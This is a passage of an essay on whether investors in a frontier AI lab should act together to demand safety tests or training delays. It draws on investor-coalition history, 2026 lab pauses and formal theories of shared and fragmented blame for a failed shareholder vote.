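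A small investor can sometimes force a more costly change. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil. It proposed its own candidates for the board, arguing that Exxon had no credible plan for a shift away from oil. It won three seats with the support of much larger shareholders, including BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which all backed at least some of its candidates. Engine No. 1 found the candidates and made the case for them, so the large funds only had to choose how to vote.

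That campaign depended on a ballot that ordinary shareholders could win. It also made a financial argument, which gave funds with no special interest in the climate a reason to join. An investor trying to restrain an AI lab might likewise persuade a reluctant co-investor by pointing to the risk of lawsuits and lost customers, even if its own concern is harm to the public.

### Keeping a coalition together

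Climate Action 100+ shows how hard it can be to keep large investors in a coalition. Investors founded it in 2017 to press the world's largest corporate greenhouse gas emitters to cut emissions, disclose their risks and improve board oversight. It grew to about 700 members. As in the campaigns that Dimson and colleagues studied, selected investors led the talks with each company.

By 2023 roughly three quarters of the target companies had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2050. The coalition deserves some credit, but governments, customers and other campaigners were pressing the same companies, and a promise about 2050 requires little action today. In *Decarbonizing Institutional Investor Portfolios*, Vesa Atta-Darkua and colleagues found that investors who joined climate initiatives of this kind made their portfolios greener mostly by moving money towards companies with lower emissions.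 They found little evidence that the investors got companies to pollute less.

In 2023 the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ announced a second phase, in which members would press companies to carry out their climate plans as well as publish them. In February 2024 the asset management arms of JPMorgan Chase and State Street left, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its smaller international arm. Pimco and Invesco also withdrew. JPMorgan said it had built its own team for talking to companies, while State Street said the new phase conflicted with its independence in voting. Republican politicians had been attacking the coalition for years, and some of its members faced legal action over their climate commitments.

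It is hard to say how much each of these reasons mattered. The timing suggests that some large members would support a coalition that asked for information but not one that asked for costly changes. But political pressure had also been rising, so they might have left anyway. Most members stayed, but the coalition lost some of its largest investors, whose votes the remaining members could not easily replace.

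Co-investors in a lab could agree at the start on what they will ask for and what they will do if the lab refuses. A coalition that first asks for disclosure and later for limits on training may find that some members agreed only to disclosure. A pledge that states the final demand might attract fewer signatures, but the signers would know how many votes they could count on.

### Investors and AI labs

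Investors in OpenAI coordinated quickly in November 2023 to restore its chief executive, Sam Altman, rather than to restrain the company. On 17 November the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for his return, although none of them could vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft also offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him.

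The employees probably had the most direct leverage, since OpenAI could hardly operate without them. But Microsoft's job offer made their threat to quit much more believable. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal led by Thrive, which the crisis put at risk. Some of the investors' influence therefore reached the board through the staff, and we can't know what the investors would have achieved without them.

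The board did not cite a safety concern as its reason for dismissing Altman, so this was not simply a case of investors defeating a safety measure. The episode does show that investors with no vote can act together over a weekend. They shared a strong financial interest and one obvious demand, that Altman come back. Investors seeking a safety condition usually have neither, since they may disagree about the danger, the tests and the length of any delay.

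Shareholders of listed technology companies have used a slower method, the advisory proposal. In 2024 the American union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. The proposals failed with about 37.5 per cent of the votes at Apple and 43 per cent at Netflix, which is high for a proposal that management opposes. A proposal at Meta that year, on false information produced by AI, received only about 17 per cent. Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 61 per cent of Meta's votes, so the 17 per cent could be around two fifths of the votes he does not control.

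These votes suggest that many investors will support a request about AI once somebody else has written it and put it on a ballot. But all three proposals asked for reports. Meta is the only one of the three companies that competes to build the most capable models, and none of the proposals would have required it to test or delay a model.

Investors have also made joint requests to technology companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social effects, has organised a coalition of investors who ask large digital companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Investors could later hold a company to these principles, but a company can adopt them without changing its plans for its next model.

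There is no known record of outside investors in any frontier lab trying together to make it pause, accept outside tests or delay a model. There is also no known record of investors responding jointly to the safety incidents and training pauses at labs in 2026. It is not known whether any investor asked for safety tests when Anthropic sought approval for its founders' voting majority. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that investors did nothing, because shareholders can press a private company by phone without leaving a public trace. A failed attempt would be especially likely to stay private, since neither the lab nor the investors would have much reason to announce it.

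## When would it be wrong for investors to combine against a lab?

Investors have a duty to coordinate only if acting together would do good. They might instead hold back a useful system, remove a safeguard or help a more reckless company take the lead. In 2026 the heads of several labs argued with their critics about when and how labs should slow down, and many of their arguments are also relevant to investors.

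### Investors may misjudge the danger

So far we have assumed that the next training run at the four-investor lab is dangerous, but real investors have to estimate the danger. Let *r* be the chance that the run is dangerous. As before, preventing a dangerous run is worth 10, and A and B each lose 2 by voting yes. Suppose that delaying a safe run leaves the public worse off by 3, because useful products arrive later. The condition is then worth 10*r* − 3(1 − *r*) − 4, which is positive only if *r* is above 7/13, a little over half. If preventing a dangerous run were worth 1,000, any chance above about 0.7 per cent would be enough. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome would be, which is very hard for investors to check.

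A mistaken delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medicine. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that pressing labs too early, even to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived, but that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risks. He suggests that companies adopt rough safeguards early and revise them as they learn more. The co-investors could likewise give their safety condition a review date and relax it if the first tests found nothing.

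Needing several investors to agree gives some protection against error. Suppose the run is safe and each of the four investors independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly voting for the condition. The condition would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. If the run is dangerous and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting for the condition, it would pass about 84 per cent of the time. But if all four rely on the same test report, they will make the same mistake together, and the chance of a mistaken restriction goes back up to 20 per cent. A should therefore send the others its evidence to check, instead of just telling them its conclusion.

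An investor's warning can have large effects before anyone outside can check it. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, and at least five other companies raised concerns. The government then barred foreign nationals from using two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned after several weeks. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the published account, thought the model was working as intended. The White House called the problem very serious but kept its evidence secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the alarm was justified.

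Even if the danger is real, a delay may achieve nothing. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He believes today's models make the extra time useful. Investors who ask for a delay should be able to say what the lab would do with it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model in November 2026.

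### Investors may loosen safeguards

A and B could use their 54 per cent to remove a safety condition as easily as to impose one, and they might have a financial motive to remove it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites PitchBook calculations according to which Anthropic's valuation made sense only if its revenue reached at least $345 billion in 2030. Investors who paid that price have reason to dislike a trust or a founder that delays products.

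The best reply is that investors have a duty to prevent a serious harm, not to combine for its own sake, so the duty gives them no reason to join a coalition that would make the harm more likely. But a coalition can change its purpose. Once A and B are used to voting together on safety, they might replace the directors who are holding back a profitable release. A pledge like the one described earlier, with a single condition and an expiry date, reduces this risk.

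Investors do not always punish caution. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the delay. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because an index provider was adding them to its indexes. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise was due to the delay, and investors might react differently to a six-month delay.

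### Other money may replace theirs

Refusing to fund a lab may change only who owns it. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, told Das (2026), in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, that people could reduce funding for AI, but that this would probably take new rules because investors want to put money in. Some investors would also have no choice, since index funds would have to buy about $4.6 billion of Anthropic's shares once the company qualified for the S&P 500, according to an estimate in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

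A boycott can also make later restraint harder. Suppose A sells its 28 per cent to the founders in protest. The founders then have 43 per cent, and B, C and D can pass the safety condition only if all three vote for it. Selling to a buyer who cares only about profit would have the same effect on that vote. An investor that wants to restrain the lab should usually keep its voting shares, unless it no longer has a real prospect of using them.

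New investors rarely replace all the money withheld, though. If the four investors refuse to put in $4 billion and newcomers supply $3 billion, the lab still has $1 billion less to spend. The benefit, if any, depends on whether the lab cuts its training budget or its safety team, and on what the newcomers want. Investors would usually do better to first offer the money with a safety condition attached.

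### A less careful rival may take the lead

By July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among AI developers that progress might soon need to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic likewise said in a June report that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a joint one, according to a summary from Fudan University. In Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, says his colleagues there believe that if they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

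This objection is stronger the more likely the rival is to overtake. Suppose that only the first lab to train a certain kind of system creates a danger, and that the chance of a disaster is 4 per cent if the four-investor lab goes first without tests, 1 per cent if it goes first with tests, and 8 per cent if a careless rival goes first. Let *x* be the chance that the tests take so long that the rival overtakes. If the investors require tests, the risk is 1 + 7*x* per cent, which is below 4 per cent as long as *x* is less than three in seven. A short delay could easily keep *x* below that, but a halt of several years probably could not.

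The labs' conduct in 2026 suggests that they can hold back somewhat on their own and stay competitive. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. Yet in September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, still described Anthropic as winning the race. However, holding back a finished model is easier than stopping work on the next one, since the lab can still use the finished model internally.

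Restraining the leading lab may also slow its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more power to raise other labs' safety standards but also accelerates the whole field. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Investors who accept this argument could still support a delay shorter than the lab's lead.

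### Pressing several labs at once

Some firms hold stakes in more than one lab and could ask all of them to take the same precautions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model that shows where this would help. It comes from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Two developers compete, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. There are four possible outcomes:

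- Both developers pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it.
- The leader pauses while the other developer hurries to catch up.

Shared investors could do the most good when both labs would like to pause but don't trust each other. They could ask both to commit at the same time and let the same outside evaluators check that they had paused. Labs lack this assurance. OpenAI said it had paused training in September at a "real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But if one lab would race whatever the other did, pressure on both might restrain only the one that complied.

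Investors cannot restrain every lab by combining. Founders with secure majorities can refuse their demands, and Chinese labs have other owners. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most about six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models in most cases. That lead limits how long even a joint American delay could last before the rival-lab objection applied again.

Joint pressure could also harm competition. It carries an antitrust risk, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also discusses for slowdowns agreed between labs, and it could raise prices. Suppose an investor owns 10 per cent of each of two labs, and a joint slowdown lets each lab charge more and earn an extra $5 billion. The investor's share of the extra profit is $1 billion, which comes from the labs' customers.

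The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that slowing the whole industry would protect established labs, because new companies could not bear the added burdens. A testing standard that each lab can meet at its own speed answers part of this objection, especially if it applies only to models above a stated level of capability. A small newcomer would then face no extra burden until its models passed that level. The tests would slow the industry less than a fixed limit would, but they would leave more room for competition.

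### Who gave investors the right to decide?

Karpf asks who should set the pace of AI and whether the industry should police itself. He directs these questions at Amodei, whose company profits from AI, but they also apply to investors, who profit from it too. Nobody elected A and B, and the patients or workers who would lose from a delay cannot vote at the shareholders' meeting.

The founders have no public mandate either, and if A and B abstain, the founders decide. So the legitimacy objection doesn't settle whether the investors should leave the decision to them. The objection is stronger against some demands than others. The owners of a chemical plant need no mandate to install a filter that protects their neighbours, but they would need one to set the output of every chemical plant in the country. Similarly, A and B may insist that their own lab test a model before training a larger one.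 It is much harder to justify an agreement among a few shareholders on how fast the whole field may advance.

Investors can also help the public decide by asking a lab to publish its test results, which legislators and voters need to know. Amodei argues that slowing down would leave more time for public debate. That is a good reason for a delay only if the lab discloses enough for people to have that debate and the investors would accept a public decision that went against them.

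### When someone else is better placed

The investors need not restrict the lab themselves if an organised body is better placed to do it and is willing and able to act in time.

Governments have more authority than investors, but in September 2026 the most important ones declined to slow AI down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". Even willing legislatures are slow. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei advises companies to agree on voluntary standards while they wait for laws. Investors could likewise impose a temporary condition that lapses once a law covers the same risk.

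A government that declines to act may have judged the proposal harmful, or it may never have looked at the evidence. If a regulator studied the co-investors' tests and concluded that they didn't work, A and B should reconsider. But Trump's refusal to slow the whole country's AI industry is little evidence of whether one lab needs better tests, and it doesn't forbid A and B to ask for them.

Trustees may be better placed than investors to demand outside evaluation. A 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy lets its trust demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. While the trust uses this power well, investors have little reason to set up a rival review. They still have a duty to support the trustees by passing on what they know and refusing to help weaken the trust. If the trustees ignored a serious warning,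 the investors would again have to consider acting themselves.

Supporting a lab's own restraint can cost investors money. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI's stock market listing would wait until 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Investors who had hoped to sell their shares could support that decision by not pressing for an earlier date. If suppliers such as Amazon ask Anthropic for caution, they could let it postpone payments for computing power when it delays a training run, so that their contracts don't make caution expensive.

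Investors can also support legislation. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI wants labs to agree on limits among themselves, while Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block dangerous training. A law would bind labs that refused to cooperate, and its limits would have more legitimacy than those in a private agreement. A joint letter from large investors in favour of such a law would avoid several of the objections to private pressure, though it might take years to have any effect.

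### Which demands survive the objections?

| Joint demand | What if the investors overestimate the danger? | What if rivals carry on as before? | Would investors be deciding for the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep existing safeguards | Little is lost if the safeguards are cheap | The lab is no worse off than before | No |
| Publish incidents and test results | The lab loses some staff time | Rivals may learn some secrets | No, the public learns more |
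| Admit outside evaluators | The lab pays for checks it didn't need | The lab can usually keep working | Mostly not |
| Delay one run for stated safety work | Some benefits arrive later | The lab loses part of its lead | To a limited extent |
| Set one speed limit for several labs | Benefits arrive later across the industry | Labs outside the agreement gain | Yes |
| Halt training at one lab indefinitely | The public may lose large benefits | A rival probably overtakes | Yes, if the lab is a leading one |

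Most of the objections don't rule out asking for disclosure and outside evaluation. Both are useful even if investors are unsure how dangerous the lab's models are, and Anthropic showed that one lab can commit to outside evaluators without waiting for other labs. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. Co-investors could ask for evaluators whom the lab does not choose, and for a public statement of anything the evaluators could not inspect.

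A short delay can also survive the objections if the lab has specific safety work to do and enough of a lead. Stopping all training at one lab survives few of them, but it could still be right if there were strong evidence that the lab's next run would itself cause a disaster. The investors should then stop that run even if a rival might later attempt a similar one, because they would gain time to warn the rival and its government.

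## How is responsibility shared when coordination fails?

Suppose the four investors had good evidence that the next training run was dangerous, the safety condition failed anyway, and the run injured people. The victims could blame the four as a group or blame each investor for its own part. Perhaps only one of these would be fair.

### Can the group be to blame when its members are not?

May (1990), in *Collective inaction and shared responsibility*, discusses groups that do nothing because they never organise. May distinguishes this from a collective omission, in which a group decides not to act, as the lab's board would if it voted against a test. Like Held, May thinks we can blame a group that has no decision procedure. But May assigns the blame to the individual members, who share responsibility for the harm according to what each could have done to get the others to act. A, which needs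 only one partner, would therefore usually bear more responsibility than D.

According to the philosopher Shannon Fyfe, May's account was new because it concerned a responsibility to step in and prevent harm rather than to refrain from interfering. Petersson is wary of extending Held's conclusions to very large groups, and notes that May extended his own conclusions to such groups. The four investors are a small group, so this concern does not apply to them.

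*On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) goes further than May and argues that sometimes only the group is responsible. It rejects a principle it calls Type-Symmetry, under which a group can be collectively responsible only if it has breached a collective duty. It claims that people who breach only individual or shared duties can together produce a wrong that we cannot divide among them.

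The lab may be an example if each of the four investors had a duty to contact the others and neglected it. No single investor's neglect was itself a failure to stop the run, but together the four left it unchecked. They might therefore be responsible for that as a group, even if they never had a collective duty to stop the run.

Collins denies that unorganised investors have duties as a group, but she could still accept this conclusion and let the victims hold the four responsible together. Schwenkenbecher, who ties fault for inaction to a duty to act, would probably object. In practice, an unorganised group cannot apologise or pay compensation, so blaming the group alone achieves little until somebody works out what its members should do.

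### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

It is also possible that no individual is to blame. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void, in which several people's actions together produce an outcome but none of them is responsible for it. They hold someone responsible for an outcome on three conditions: the person can act autonomously, contributed to the outcome, and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

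Under their test, an action contributes to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce that outcome, so a contributor need not be pivotal. Suppose nobody votes for the safety condition. Together with A and D, the founders hold 54 per cent of the votes, so these refusals alone are enough to defeat it. Without D's refusal, the founders and A would have only 43 per cent, which is not enough. D therefore contributed to the defeat, and similar sums show that A, B and C did too.

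A yes vote, by contrast, cannot contribute to the defeat. Each investor could therefore have avoided contributing, and all four are responsible unless voting yes was unreasonable. Braham and van Hees assume that every available alternative is reasonable. An investor that was certain of standing alone could dispute this, because on the earlier figures a yes vote would have cost it 2 and achieved nothing. It would find it much harder to argue that making a phone call was unreasonable.

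Voids can still occur when people cannot talk. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different one of two equally likely places. Neither could have made a meeting more likely by choosing differently, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. A and B would be in the same position if the ballot offered two equally good conditions, outside testers and a six-month delay, and each investor could support only one. If they had no way to communicate and supported different conditions, neither would be responsible for the failure of both conditions. If they could have called each other but didn't, they would not have this excuse.

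A void can also arise from false but justified beliefs. In the earlier case, A and C voted yes, but a false message led B and D to abstain. Neither B nor D had reason to think that abstaining would contribute to a defeat, so nobody is responsible for the defeat. Braham and van Hees once argued that such voids are too rare in committees to worry about, but they now find this argument unconvincing outside committees.

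The philosopher Philip Pettit described another kind of case, which Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss as the "problem of no hands" in a draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*. Suppose investors A, B and C have agreed to lift an existing safety condition if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Were the testers competent? Did the model pass? Has the lab fixed its security? Each investor answers no to a different question, so each question gets two yes votes and they lift the condition, even though all three think it should have stayed. Pettit claims no individual is responsible for the result in such cases.

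Braham and van Hees reply that the members could have voted strategically, answering no to a question when they believed the answer was yes. Pettit's void exists only if morality forbids this, and Braham and van Hees think it does not. Any of the investors could also have taken the more honest option of pointing out, before they lifted the condition, that nobody wanted to lift it.

More generally, Braham and van Hees prove that no rule for group decisions can have all of the following features, at least when there are three or more possible outcomes:

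- No single person can dictate the result.
- Somebody is responsible for every feature of the result.
- Everyone who is responsible for some feature of the result is responsible for exactly the same features.

When the last condition fails, Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented. The ballot with two safety conditions produces both fragmentation and a void. If A supported outside testers and B supported a delay, A is responsible for defeating the delay and B for defeating the testers, but neither is responsible for the fact that no condition passed. A founder with a majority of the votes would remove both problems, since the founder alone would answer for the result, but the investors would then have no joint control. Braham and van Hees conclude that we should accept fragmentation to avoid voids. The victims would at least have somebody to blame, although each investor could dispute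 how much its own part mattered.

### Dividing the blame by formula

Suppose all four investors bear some blame for a failed vote. The simplest division gives each of them 25 per cent of the blame, which treats D as equal to A although A has more than twice the votes. A division by stake instead gives each investor a share proportional to its votes. The four hold 85 per cent of the votes together, so A's share of the blame is 28/85, or about 33 per cent, and B, C and D get about 31, 24 and 13 per cent.

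Votes are a poor measure of power, however, as the comparison between C and D showed. The Banzhaf index instead counts the winning coalitions that would fail if a given investor left. With the founders opposed, the lab has six winning coalitions:

- **A and B:** either can break it.
- **A, B and C:** A or B can break it, but C cannot.
- **A, B and D:** A or B can break it, but D cannot.
- **A, C and D:** any of the three can break it.
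- **B, C and D:** any of the three can break it.
- **All four:** nobody can break it alone.

A and B can each break four winning coalitions, while C and D can each break two, which makes twelve in total. A and B therefore each get a third, and C and D each get a sixth. Under the two-thirds rule, A, B and C would each get a third and D would get nothing, because D can't break any winning coalition.

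All three methods measure an investor's position before the vote, so they would give A the same share whether it campaigned for the condition or against it. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that depends on how people voted. An investor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of changes to others' votes that would have made the investor pivotal. An investor whose action was not a cause of the outcome scores 0.

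The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the winner's supporters is pivotal, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the winner gets all eleven, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

Suppose no investor in the lab backs the safety condition. A would have been pivotal if B had voted yes. That takes one change, so A scores 1/2, and so does B. C would have been pivotal only if D and one of the two larger investors, A or B, had voted yes. That takes two changes, so C scores 1/3, and so does D.

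Now suppose only A backs the condition. A scores 0 because its yes vote did not help defeat the condition. B could have passed the condition by joining A, so B scores 1. C and D could have passed it by both joining A, but neither could have done so alone, so each scores 1/2.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Shares by stake | 33% | 31% | 24% | 13% | 100%, before rounding |
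| Banzhaf index | 4/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern, nobody backs the condition | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Chockler and Halpern, only A backs it | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Chockler and Halpern also suggest a weighted version for cases where some people contribute more than others. An investor's score is then its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the lightest set of changes that would make it pivotal. In their example, two people leave 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, and the porch collapses. The example doesn't quite show the need for weights, because either person could have saved the porch by leaving nothing, so both score 1 with or without them.

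In the lab, weighting investors by their votes does change their scores. If nobody backs the condition, A scores 28/(28 + 26), or about 0.52, and B about 0.48. The lightest set that would make C pivotal is B and D, with 37 votes, so C scores 20/57, or about 0.35. For D it is B and C, with 46 votes, so D scores 11/57, or about 0.19.

### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Chockler and Halpern's scores need not add up to 1, as shares of a whole must. They add up to 5/3 when nobody backs the condition and to 2 when only A does. Under the two-thirds rule, they happen to add up to 1 when nobody backs it, with A, B and C each scoring 1/3 and D scoring 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the measure, points out that the scores do not behave like probabilities.

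This would be a defect only if each harm came with a fixed amount of blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that it doesn't, so one person's responsibility need not shrink when others are also responsible. If two gunmen fire at the same instant and either shot would have killed the victim, neither is less responsible than he would have been alone. Similarly, the victims of the training run can fully blame both A, for ignoring the danger, and B.

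Zimmerman's point counts against equal shares, shares by stake and the Banzhaf index, at least as measures of blame, because under all of them one investor's share can grow only if another's shrinks. It also raises a problem for Chockler and Halpern's measure. Suppose C and D abstain and A refuses to vote for the condition. If B votes yes, A scores 1. If B also refuses, A scores only 1/2 for the same refusal. It seems wrong that B's unwillingness should make A less blameworthy.

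Chockler and Halpern partly concede this. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, since it records how close someone came to making the difference. They also admit that it gives a voter the same score for a 1–0 victory as for a 100–99 victory, although the second voter may feel responsibility is more diffuse. A low score therefore doesn't show that an investor behaved well. The scores are more useful for identifying whose support would have been enough, and so whom A should approach first next time.

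### What the formulas leave out

Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgements must consider people's intentions, the alternatives they had and what those would have led to, but deliberately leave these out of their definitions. They account for knowledge through a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

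Suppose B abstains, believing there is a 1/4 chance that only A will vote yes and a 3/4 chance that nobody will. B would score 1 if A votes yes and 1/2 if nobody does, so B's degree of blame is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. If A had told B that A would certainly vote yes, B's degree of blame would be 1.

An investor could keep its degree of blame low by not finding out what the others intend. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if we judge by what the doctor believed. But a lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known about the risk and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high by that standard. Similarly, if B would have learned from a short call that A was going to vote yes, we should judge B as if it had made the call.

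The measure still leaves out how difficult or burdensome it would have been to act. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* begins with a city council election in Kentucky in which Robert McDonald and his opponent tied at 669 votes each. McDonald's wife had not voted. She had been working extra hours while training as a nurse, and when she called him ten minutes before the polls closed, he told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, so her degree of responsibility for the tie is 1, but he did not blame her. She had a good excuse, and he had helped make the decision.

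The votes also don't show who blocked an attempt to organise. If C privately persuades D to stay away, C gets the same score as if it had merely abstained. We could add C's conversation with D to the causal model as a further possible cause of the defeat. But the formula doesn't determine which conversations to include, so somebody has to investigate what happened before calculating the scores.

### How observers assign blame

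People who have never seen these formulas may still assign blame in a similar way. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado and the economist Ro'i Zultan.

In Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Spreading the Blame* (2010), each participant teamed up with three computer players to count the triangles in complicated diagrams. The rule for combining their four answers into a team result varied. After each round, participants judged how responsible each player was for the win or loss. Their judgements depended on the rule as well as on how well each player had counted, and Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted them better than the other models tested.

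*Finding Fault* (2012), by Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, used teams in which some players depended on each other more than others did. Participants blamed a player who failed more for the team's loss if a teammate had succeeded but needed that player to succeed too. They blamed the player less if the successful teammate could have done the job alone. Among the lab's investors, C and D depend on each other in this way when A votes yes and B abstains. Observers would therefore probably blame D more for abstaining if C had voted yes than if C had also abstained.

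In a 2013 paper, the same three researchers argued that people consider both whether someone made a difference and how important that person seemed beforehand. Chockler and Halpern's measure is closer to the first consideration, and the Banzhaf index is closer to the second. Observers who use both considerations might blame A more than C for a failed vote even when neither was pivotal.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to how people would judge the investors, because a player who miscounts triangles has usually tried and failed, whereas an investor that abstains could have voted yes. The results also describe how people assign blame, which may not be how they should assign it. If observers blame each investor less because the others were equally unwilling, they may be making the mistake that Zimmerman described.

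### Four investors after a failed vote

Suppose all four investors know that the safety condition is on the ballot. A pays for a review of the lab's test results, which finds that the next run is dangerous. A sends the review to C and D and asks for their votes. C knows B's managers well and offers to pass the review on to B. But C is afraid of losing its place in the lab's next funding round, so it votes no and never contacts B. D doesn't open A's message. B has read the lab's test results, is worried and would vote yes if anybody asked. It hears nothing, assumes that nobody else is interested and abstains. The condition fails with only A's 28 per cent in favour, and the run injures people.

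Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns a responsibility of 0 to A, 1 to B, and 1/2 each to C and D. B scores highest because adding its vote alone to A's would have been enough, but that doesn't make B the most blameworthy.

**A organised.** It found the evidence, shared it, asked for support and voted as it said it would. Its one mistake was to rely on C to reach B, the only partner it needed. Calling B directly would have been sensible, but A had no reason to distrust C, so it deserves little blame. If C had warned A that it might not pass the review on, A would have been much more at fault for not contacting B directly.

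**B would have joined if asked.** It meets Aas's condition for an excuse, since it was ready to act once it had reason to expect support. It deserves no blame for refusing, because nobody asked it. But B was worried about the run and told no one. Lawford-Smith would fault it for not signaling its willingness, and B was as well placed as A to make the first call. It deserves some blame for waiting, though less than C or D.

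**C refused.** It knew about the danger and had no objection to the tests, but put its place in the funding round first. It also kept the review from B after offering to pass it on, which probably prevented A and B from passing the condition with 54 per cent. C deserves the most blame of the four. It would deserve less if it had honestly concluded that the tests were worthless and told A so, because A could then have answered the objection or gone to B itself.

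**D never inquired.** It didn't know about the danger, but only because it ignored a message from a co-investor. Like the doctor, it should answer for what it would have known if it had taken an easy precaution. D's vote would have brought the total to only 39 per cent, but if D had read the review, it could also have called B. How much blame D deserves depends on why it didn't open the message. D was careless if it overlooked the email, but its position is closer to C's if it suspected bad news and chose not to read it.

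These verdicts depend on what the investors stood to lose. If C were a small fund that would have collapsed without its place in the next round, it might have had a good excuse for voting no. It would still have had no excuse for keeping the review from B, since it could have told A that it wouldn't pass the review on.

### Who should repair the harm?

Blame is a judgement about how someone behaved. Liability to repair a harm is a duty to compensate the victims or otherwise put things right, and it doesn't always depend on fault. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that we often have responsibilities for results as well as for our efforts. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for getting the people on board safely to their destination, not just for trying to. Someone who owns a dangerous business might likewise have to help its victims even if they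 did nothing wrong.

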